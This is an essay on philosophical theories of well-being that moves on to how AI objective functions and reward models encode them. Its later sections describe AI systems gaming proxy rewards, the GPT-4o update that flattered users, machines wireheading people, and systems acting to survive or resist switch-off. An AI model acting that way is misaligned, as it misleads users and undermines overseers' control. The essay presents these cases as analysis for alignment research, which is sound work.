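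Brandt doubted that satisfied desire could measure how well a life goes, because desires change. A boy of six might resolve to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he has come to hate roller coasters by then, it is hard to believe that riding one would do him any good. Harsanyi replies that we should count only a person's present preferences, so the boy's old wish would not count when he is fifty. But this does not help when preferences depend on the choice itself. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a person who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single.

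### Railton's adviser

A fully informed woman would not want a map, since she would already know the way, but the actual woman may need one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what an informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Loeb (1995) quotes his definition and explains why such theories appeal to people. If I want to see a man hanged and then learn that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused, my desire vanishes, and this seems like an improvement.

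Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This explains how something can be good for Lonnie even though he does not desire it.

Railton insisted that a person's good must be able to engage him. It would be strange to call a life best for someone who would remain indifferent to it however well he understood it. This is the strongest argument for all these accounts, and it counts against forcing a different life on the contented pig for his own good. But the pig may still be missing something, because the capacity to care about it may be part of what he has lost. The adviser has the same motives as the person advised, except where information changes them, so if facts alone would not make the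 pig care about a better life, his adviser may recommend the life he already has.

Railton thought a naturalistic account of "good" could be justified if it explained how people learn what is good for them and why they care about it. Like Brandt, he did not claim to report what people already mean by the word, so Moore's test of meaning does not refute his account, any more than it refutes the claim that water is H₂O. But an account justified in this way has to fit our considered judgments about good and bad lives, including our judgment about the pig.

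### Lewis and the desire to desire

Unlike Railton, David Lewis claimed that a definition of value in terms of desire was true by virtue of meaning. Pigden reports that before presenting *Dispositional theories of value* in 1989, Lewis joked, "I am the person Moore warned you against." In the reprinted version (Lewis 1999), he holds that values are whatever we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Like Russell, Lewis wanted to explain why beliefs about what is good tend to motivate us.

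Whether the contented pig is a problem for Lewis's definition depends on who "we" are, a question he says the definition raises. The pig can be wrong about his own life if "we" are people in general, since most people would not desire to desire that life after imagining it fully, but he cannot be wrong if "we" are only the pig and others like him. Lewis also admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values if we had been disposed differently. If it does imply this, a population that had all become contented pigs would have nothing to regret.

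Lewis thought that a correct definition need not be obvious, and that people who claim to imagine a difference between what is good and what we would ideally desire to desire have not thought the case through. He thought they should describe something bad that ideal people would be inclined to value, or something good that they would not. Pigden finds examples in science fiction, where aliens see humans as a blight on every planet humans reach. Perhaps the universe would be better if we died out, but even ideal humans would probably not desire to desire our extinction.

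The aliens' opinion, like Luther's low view of our desires, is some evidence against Lewis's definition, but not proof. People who fully imagined the harm they were doing to every other creature might come to wish that they wanted to disappear, and Lewis's definition would then count their disappearance as good, as the aliens do.

### Desires whose satisfaction does us no good

Parfit describes meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If a person's good consists in the fulfilment of all his desires, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe. Counting only the desires he would have with more information does not avoid this result, because his desire contained no mistake.

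Sobel shows that counting every preference toward a person's good also rules out clear-headed self-sacrifice. A woman who gives up her career to nurse a neighbour, knowing what she will lose, has done what she most wanted to do, so if everything she wants counts as her own good, she has sacrificed nothing.

The usual reply is to count only desires about one's own life. Sidgwick made a similar restriction when he left out what a man wants for other people. Parfit illustrates the restriction with an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's own life does not go worse on this view, because his desire was about the child. But if a child's life goes badly because of mistakes he made in raising the child, his desire to be a good parent is unfulfilled, and his own life is worse even though he never finds out. The restriction gives plausible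 results, but it is not clear which desires are about one's own life, since anyone can restate a desire that strangers recover as a desire to live in a world where they do.

Parfit's other case concerns desires that are plainly about the person's own life. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take. Every morning you will wake with an intense desire for another injection, which will become very painful if not satisfied within an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your regret at being an addict has a strength of 2 each day. In a year you would fulfil desires with a total strength of 3,650 and frustrate desires with a total strength of 730, a net gain of 2,920. If we add up fulfilled desires, the addiction has done you a great deal of good. Parfit finds this implausible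 even for someone who rejects hedonism.

Parfit objects to the proposal that we ignore desires a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony intensely desires that it stop, but would prefer not to have this desire, since without it he would not be in pain. Ignoring the desire would absurdly imply that the agony was not bad for him. The example is also a problem for using Lewis's idea to measure a person's good, because the sufferer desires relief but does not desire to desire it.

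Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about a large part of one's life or all of it. You would rather not be an addict, and that preference decides the matter because you have already taken into account the desires for the drug you would have each morning. You could also prefer fifty excellent years to an endless life barely worth living, although the fulfilled desires of the endless life would eventually add up to more. Chris Heathwood defends adding up desires, but he counts only those whose objects genuinely attract us and excludes mere urges to act, which may include the addict's craving.

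Neither repair changes the result for the contented pig, who likes his life as a whole and finds every part of it attractive. Parfit suggests that we should also consider the preferences a person would have had in the other lives open to him. If the pig would have been much gladder to be a scholar than he is to be a pig, the scholar's life would have been better for him. But this test depends on how glad he would be in each life, and people can be intensely glad of very little.

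### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, points out that if we judge by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by going without the grapes, although he dismissed them only because he could not have them. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. He contrasts it with learning, which is not undone just by returning to one's old situation, and with the Stoic practice of deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox's preference changes without his awareness, to relieve his frustration.

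Poor and oppressed people also adapt their desires to their circumstances. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams note that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. Sen later argued that people deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies. A survey of satisfied wants could then show them doing well, and a government could improve its score by lowering their hopes.

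Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to show that the problem remains even if we can measure and add up satisfaction exactly. Suppose villagers rate their life at 10 by their standards at the time. After they move to industrial towns they want more, and by their new standards they rate town life at 6 and village life at 3. They would not go back, but they are less satisfied than before. A utilitarian who only ranks preferences cannot say which life is better, because the same people prefer the village before the move and the town after it. A utilitarian who measures satisfaction has to say that they should have stayed in the village, since 10 is more than 6. Elster thinks this cannot always be right, because people whose wants are no longer shaped by what they lack have gained a kind of independence that may be worth some frustration.

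An informed-desire theorist can reply that the fox and the villagers don't know what the alternatives are like, and that their wants would change if they did. Sidgwick's definition already supports part of this reply, because it refers to what a person would desire if he thought he could get it. The fox would want the grapes if he thought he could reach them. The reply is good in many cases. For example, a woman who has never met an educated woman may want schooling as soon as she meets one.

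But a resigned person may be well informed. After forty years of learning not to want things, she may know exactly what other people have and still not want it. To discount her contentment, we have to say that she did not form her wants in the right way, and Elster admits that he has no general test for that. He suggests that we can at least trust a want more when the person was free to choose otherwise. But Sidgwick's pig may have had every opportunity to live differently, so this suggestion may not give us a reason to discount the pig's wants.

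### Can one person compare every life?

Except for Harsanyi's initial appeal to observed choice, all these accounts depend on what someone would want under improved conditions, and many require complete information. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person could lead. She doubts that anyone could occupy it, because how a life strikes us depends on what we are like. A bold person and a timid one, for example, would learn different things from a year at sea. A fully informed adviser would therefore need to combine incompatible traits.

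Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. To compare lives properly, the fully informed adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But what life in a closed religious community is like may depend on never having known anything else, so someone who remembers being a journalist cannot experience it that way. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and remember them all at the end, but nobody can say how a mind suddenly filled with thousands of lives would react, or why its reaction should decide what is good for an ordinary person. The adviser might see ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and wish their former self dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

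Defenders of desire theories can reply that a woman choosing between medicine and farming does not need to know every possible life or rank the two exactly. She can learn a good deal by trying each for a summer and talking to doctors and farmers, and it may be that neither of two such different lives is better for her. Hedonists also have to rely on memory and imagination, and Sidgwick could not always compare his own pleasures.

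If we require only *better* information, however, we have to decide how much is enough and which facts matter. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, but not what it is like to be a monk. A good friend would see this because she already has some idea of what is good for him. The theory cannot use that idea to choose the information, because it is supposed to explain the idea in terms of informed desire.

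In 2005 David Enoch asked why information should matter at all. If there is an independent truth about what is good for us, we have an obvious reason to correct our desires, since doing so helps us find that truth. But if our desires *make* things good, it is unclear why they need correcting. Sobel answers that a person should want the thing as it really is, not as he wrongly pictures it. That justifies telling Ron about his medicine and showing the fox the grapes, but it gives us no reason to overrule a contented pig who sees his life accurately. Anyone who still thinks the life is bad for him has to appeal, as Sidgwick did, to what he ought to want.

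## Choosing an objective function for an AI system

People who build AI systems have to act on some view of what people ought to want, even if they never discuss it. An *objective function* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize. They can use the number of games won if the system only plays chess, but if it advises people about their health, work and marriages, they need a quantity that goes up when those people's lives go better. They therefore have to decide what makes a life go better. Researchers call the wider task of getting AI systems to act on human values *alignment*.

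Writers on alignment mostly come from economics and decision theory. Few of them discuss Sidgwick or Moore, so most resemblances to the Victorian debate are not borrowed from it. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) does discuss Moore, and applies his naturalistic fallacy to systems that learn values by imitating people. It argues that because people often behave badly, designers should instead anchor a system in ideas about intrinsic value. This is a sensible warning against inferring what is right from what people do, but that inference is a naturalistic fallacy only in the later use of Moore's phrase. Someone can train a system on human behaviour without thinking that "good" means "what people do". Designers who start from intrinsic value also still have to decide what has it.

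### Written and learned objectives

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes a textbook that compares rewards to pleasure and pain. The comparison concerns the role of rewards in learning and does not imply that the system feels anything.

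Sometimes designers write the reward themselves. Gabriel describes a system that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The designers had used the score as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of what they wanted.

Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to someone whose father has just died. For tasks like this, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the main system to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, these methods usually assume that people choose better options more often but not always.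 In a common version, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If raters choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, A's score is about 1 point higher. The difference is the same whether 73 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, or every rater hesitates and picks A about three times in four, so the scores do not show how much better anyone thinks A is. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a newer method called direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model, but it still learns from people's choices, and both methods rely on the economists' theory of revealed preference.

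Developers may also combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company trains the models behind ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight OpenAI gives each signal determines how much extra user approval can make up for a less accurate answer. Sidgwick challenged people who believed in several goods to say how they would compare them, and a developer who combines reward signals has to do so by giving each one a numerical weight.

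### An illustration

Suppose the true value of a life is its pleasure multiplied by its knowledge, and we have ten units of effort, each of which can produce one unit of pleasure or one of knowledge. Splitting the effort evenly gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest possible value. Putting it all into pleasure gives 10 × 0 = 0.

Pleasure may still have looked like an excellent measure before anyone tried to maximise it. Suppose people had always divided their effort evenly between pleasure and knowledge. Those with two units of effort had 1 of pleasure and a value of 1, those with four had 2 of pleasure and a value of 4, and those with six had 3 of pleasure and a value of 9. A researcher would find that people with more pleasure always had better lives. She might reasonably tell a machine to maximise pleasure, but the machine could then break the connection she had observed by moving effort from knowledge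 to pleasure.

She might not notice at first. If value is pleasure multiplied by knowledge, a person with 2 units of pleasure and 8 of knowledge starts at 16. Moving effort towards pleasure, one unit at a time, raises the value to 21, 24 and then 25, before it falls through 24, 21, 16 and 9 to 0. A trial that stopped at 25 would have shown only improvement.

The result depends on multiplying pleasure by knowledge, which makes them an organic unity in Moore's sense, since each is worth nothing without the other. If value were pleasure plus knowledge, every division of effort would give 10, and maximising pleasure would do no harm. If Sidgwick were right and value were only pleasure, putting all the effort into pleasure would be best. So we cannot tell whether the machine has failed until we decide what is good.

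### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave a general version of this point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several things, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve the things in its objective only by taking resources away from the rest.

One example is a service that recommends videos or posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, a total of 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the total may rise at first, to 20 when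 all four are at 5. But the objective is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are at 0, where the total is only about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually make things worse than they were at the start, with no limit on how bad they can get. Roughly, the more we have of each good, the less an extra unit must be worth compared with what we give up for it, and at least one neglected good must be able to fall very far. These conditions are plausible for many goods, but they are assumptions about value. They do not hold if the objective leaves out only things that do not matter.

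In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's (2026) criticism that this model covers too few kinds of proxy. An objective might include everything we value but represent it too simply, and Cross and colleagues show that such an objective can also be disastrous. In a simpler model, they imagine a system that controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The system's objective assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1. A system that maximises this objective will crash the trains, even though the objective is right about three of the four settings.

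Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and assigning the wrong value to one setting could be enough to cause a disaster. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, only an objective that matches their values everywhere is sure to be safe in this model. They show that a disastrous objective could pass a test that allows some disagreement, but not how often training would produce one.

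An objective can also go wrong by treating a means as an end, as Spencer's miser does with money. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the system gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the reward is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 0.1 per step. If the designers mistakenly give a reward of 5 for each step spent at a stage on the way to the goal, the system earns far more by staying at that stage forever, so an error that is small compared with the goal's reward completely changes what the system does.

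### Satisfied desire: a model that pleased its users

On April 25th 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new model had generally done well in OpenAI's behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier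 statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each may have played a part, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, its explanation fits Sidgwick's point about the champagne drinker. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, but not whether they would have wanted it if they had foreseen the results of acting on it.

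The theory that our good is satisfied desire can therefore explain what went wrong. Most users do not want a flatterer for an adviser, and would have disliked the praise if they had known that the model gave it to everyone. A harder case for the theory is a user who knows all this and still wants to hear that his bad novel is brilliant. To refuse him for his own good, OpenAI would need a standard that does not come from his desires. Its published rules discourage sycophancy whatever the user prefers.

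Developers also must combine many people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the usual way of pooling them is equivalent to a voting method that counts how people rank the options but ignores how strongly they feel. Five raters who find a joke mildly amusing can outvote one whom it humiliates. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and no single default personality could suit all their preferences.

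### Russell and Yudkowsky on what people really want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers should not give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. By preferences, he means everything people care about in the whole future, not only what they click on or buy.

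The machine's uncertainty about what its plans are worth to its owner is meant to keep it under control. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a plan being worth 10 to her and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and she knows the plan's value and will stop a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let her switch it off, which it would lack if it were certain that its plan was good.

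This improves on maximising a score, but it works only if the owner judges the plan well. Learning her preferences from her behaviour is also difficult. A chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose, but a machine can infer this only if it assumes she was trying to win and made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as that people always try to frustrate their own preferences. Designers therefore have to assume which human choices are mistakes, and these assumptions partly depend on what the designers think it makes sense to want.

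A perfect record of people's preferences would not answer the objections to desire theories. Gabriel raises several of these objections against AI systems that follow people's choices, and Russell knew that malicious and changing preferences cause difficulties for his proposal. If someone were content to live like a pig, Russell's machine could learn exactly what he wants and would then help him continue living that way.

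Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the more ambitious proposal in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should act only where different people's extrapolated wishes would agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare this proposal with ideal-observer theories of the good. It is also close to the informed-desire accounts of Rawls and Railton. But being more the people we wished we were involves more than being better informed, and this part of the proposal resembles Lewis's idea that we value what we desire to desire.

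The proposal therefore has the same problems as those accounts, and at least one more. People who learned the same facts in a different order, or with different people, might end up with different wishes, so a programmer would have to decide which way of growing wiser counts as the right one. Requiring agreement prevents the AI from imposing one group's wishes on everybody else, but if people's improved wishes still conflicted about most things, the AI would have very little to do.

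### Ratings as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that alignment means satisfying preferences. They note that we usually have reasons for our preferences. A woman may prefer one job to another because it is honest work, and she would change her mind if she learned that it was not. They also doubt that satisfying informed preferences is enough, because people's values can change even when they have not learned anything or reasoned better. An AI system that serves whatever a person wants now may also gain by changing his wants to ones that are easier to satisfy.

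They argue that a rater who calls one answer more helpful than another is judging how well the answer meets a standard of helpfulness, much as someone might judge an umbrella by whether it keeps out the rain, rather than reporting what she wants for herself. Her ratings are therefore evidence about the standard and are not themselves what matters. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this does not show that it would be good, all things considered, for a model to do so.

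"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that developers should train a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help set those standards. A good assistant would respect people's values without manipulating them, leave hard choices to the person concerned, and refuse to help harm others. Developers would then not have to measure how good a whole life is. But Spencer calls a knife good when it cuts well, and an assistant, like that knife, can be good of its kind and still serve a bad purpose. The people who set the standards must decide when an assistant should obey a user and when it should warn him, and to decide that they will need some idea of what is good for him.

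### Pleasure: smiling faces and electrodes

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed designing superintelligent machines to make people happy. They would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) recounts Yudkowsky's objection that a machine which counted smiling faces could get the highest score by filling the universe with tiny artificial ones. Hibbard and others replied that a machine which mistook these for happiness would not be very intelligent.

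The reply underestimates the problem. A machine might understand that a plastic face feels nothing and make plastic faces anyway, because its objective counts faces. Understanding what its designers meant would not make it share their aim. But the objection is to using smiles as a proxy for pleasure, and a hedonist could make it too, since a universe of plastic faces contains no pleasure.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that a machine with the goal of making us happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. He also discusses turning the matter within reach into "hedonium", which is matter organised to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. These examples count against pleasure itself as a measure of the good, because the machine need not have misunderstood anything. If pleasure is the only ultimate good, and the machine produces the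 most pleasure possible, it has done the best thing it could.

Anyone who shares Moore's judgment about his heaven of low pleasures has a reason not to give a powerful machine the objective of maximizing pleasure. Hedonists have replies to Moore, and the two sides can leave their disagreement unresolved when the question is only what to believe. But a machine that replaced everyone's friendships and work with bliss could not easily restore them if Moore turned out to be right, so even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true has a reason to be cautious.

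Sidgwick's definition of pleasure creates another problem for the hedonist. If only the person who has a feeling can judge how pleasant it is, a machine can never measure pleasure directly. It has to rely on signs such as smiles, reports or brain activity, and any of these could become unreliable once the machine tried to increase it. The problem is worse for artificial minds, because we do not know whether they feel anything. Heylighen argues that feeling requires a vulnerable living body. If he is right, a universe full of computers running programs meant to be blissful would contain no pleasure.

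Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning suits theories like utilitarianism because both involve maximising a total. He warns that the methods engineers use may influence which values they can build in. Rights, for instance, are harder to express as a quantity to maximise. But being easy to program doesn't make hedonism more likely to be true, and Moore made the same point about its simplicity.

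### Survival: accelerationism and the direction of evolution

*Effective accelerationism*, a movement that wants AI development to go faster, has revived the survival measure. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, set out its principles under pseudonyms in 2022. They argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that are better at capturing and using energy, and that this explains why life and intelligence have spread. They wanted people to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, and had no special attachment to biological life.

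The movement mostly gives advice about policy and has not proposed a formula for training machines. But its argument would support an objective such as the energy a civilisation captures, and Moore's complaint about Spencer applies here. Even if physics favours civilisations that use more energy, the movement still has to show that they are better. The universe has no will, so its supposed preference is only a prediction of what will happen, and a correct prediction would come true whether or not anyone helped.

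A more careful accelerationist could treat growth as a criterion. Richer societies have usually had less hunger and disease, so growth has often been a sign that people's lives were improving. But it could stop being one in the future that accelerationists welcome. Bostrom describes a society of great economic and technological achievement in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a Disneyland without children. Such a society might spread for millions of years and use the energy of whole stars. Sidgwick would have found nothing desirable in it, and only someone who values complex organisation for its own sake could disagree.

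Evolution could also produce results that even accelerationists would regret. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and armies will tend to favour AI systems that are selfish and hard to control. Like T. H. Huxley, he thinks we should resist selection when its results are bad.

Heylighen also starts from survival, but he uses it to explain where values come from. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and he thinks the difference between good and bad originates there. An animal's sense of taste, for example, acts as a proxy for natural selection by making it spit out a bitter berry that might be poisonous. He argues that language models have no drive to survive, because they get their goals from users. He does not conclude that we should give machines that drive, but that we should make sure language models apply the ethical values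 they have learned from human writing.

A system could still protect itself without valuing survival as an end. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources because these help it complete its task. Heylighen thinks this reasoning assumes calculations that no real computer could perform. But a system needs only a rough plan to predict that it can't finish a long task if it is switched off halfway.

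### Is a good enough criterion all we need?

Designers could reply that they need only a usable sign of the ultimate good, even an imperfect one, and never claimed to have found the good itself. Teachers learn something about students' understanding from exam results, although the two are not the same. If an assistant that users rate highly is usually better than one they rate badly, the ratings are worth using even if they are not part of any true theory of the good.

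This is correct but incomplete, and most current practice depends on it. Training a system to increase a sign can make the sign less reliable, an effect known as *Goodhart's law*. Heylighen's example is a teacher who prepares pupils for one exam instead of helping them understand the subject. Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. They trained models to score highly on a learned reward model, then checked the answers with a larger reward model that stood in for people's real judgments. As training went on, the scores given by the larger model rose and then fell, while those given by the first kept improving.

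Designers can respond by limiting how far a system pursues its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys several proposals of this kind. One of them, the *quantiliser*, chooses at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose that in the earlier illustration people ordinarily put between 3 and 7 of their ten units into pleasure. A quantiliser might choose at random between the two most pleasant options, 6 and 7, which have values of 24 and 21. The average is 22.5, far better than the 0 from maximising pleasure. But a random choice among all five ordinary options would average 23, so the quantiliser avoids disaster without improving on ordinary behaviour.

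Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The machine could leave unchanged everything its objective omits, though this is hard when nobody can list those things. Or people could keep updating the objective so that it always includes what matters most at the time. In the illustration, they would tell the machine to increase pleasure until it reached 5 and then stop. Updating the objective works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent them from changing its objective.

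Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward is often harmless when the task is narrow, such as buying groceries, because people know roughly how to balance price against quality. This reply is weaker for systems with wider powers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that improving reward models and fixed statements of our values still leaves weaknesses that become more serious as systems become more capable.

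All these remedies also need someone who can tell when the criterion has failed. In OpenAI's case, the users' ratings did not reveal the problem, but the expert testers noticed something was wrong because they had their own idea of a good answer.

### Fair agreement instead of moral truth

Gabriel doubts that designers should try to find the true theory of the good and build it into machines. He thinks no theory we have is likely to be completely true, since each has consequences that are very hard to accept. Even if someone found the true theory, she could not expect to persuade everyone, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. If she built it into a powerful technology anyway, she would impose her values on others. He therefore asks how people who disagree could fairly choose the principles that AI systems follow.

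Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. People might find principles they already share, such as basic human rights, even if their religious or philosophical reasons for accepting them differ. They might ask what principles they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. Or they might vote, or combine their views in some other fair way. *A matter of principle?*, a 2025 article by Gabriel and Keeling summarised on the PhilPeople page *Geoff Keeling*, argues that telling a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance, and proposes aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes.

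Gabriel's fair process for agreeing on principles answers the question of who may decide for everyone when people disagree, which Sidgwick and Moore hardly considered. It does not make the agreed principles true, and Gabriel does not claim that it does. Moore could still ask whether what everyone has fairly agreed to is good. A fair process among living people might also neglect animals and future generations, who cannot take part, and Sidgwick's "equal concern for all existence" would require someone to speak for them.

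Some writers hope that AI could help us find the moral truth instead. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares ethics with mathematics, where a correct proof is correct whether a human or a machine discovers it. If there are moral truths, a sufficiently rational machine might recognise them even if its designers had not. Peter Singer also compares moral truth with mathematical truth, and in an interview with the Future of Life Institute he discussed how objective ethics might affect alignment. But *Against Coercion* also recognises that even if moral values are real, what they are and how to discover them remain open questions. We also have no accepted way to check a machine's claim that only pleasure is good, as we do for a proof. People who found the claim implausible would not know whether the machine had discovered something they had missed or had learned a mistake from its training.

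Agreement on principles also doesn't settle what a system should do in each case. A doctor's AI assistant whose principles include both honesty and kindness may have to choose between telling a frightened patient everything and keeping her calm. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how the people who rate answers decide such conflicts, and argues that developers leave them too much unexamined freedom. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of rated examples. Raters then have to decide for themselves how much the patient's peace of mind is worth compared with knowing the truth.
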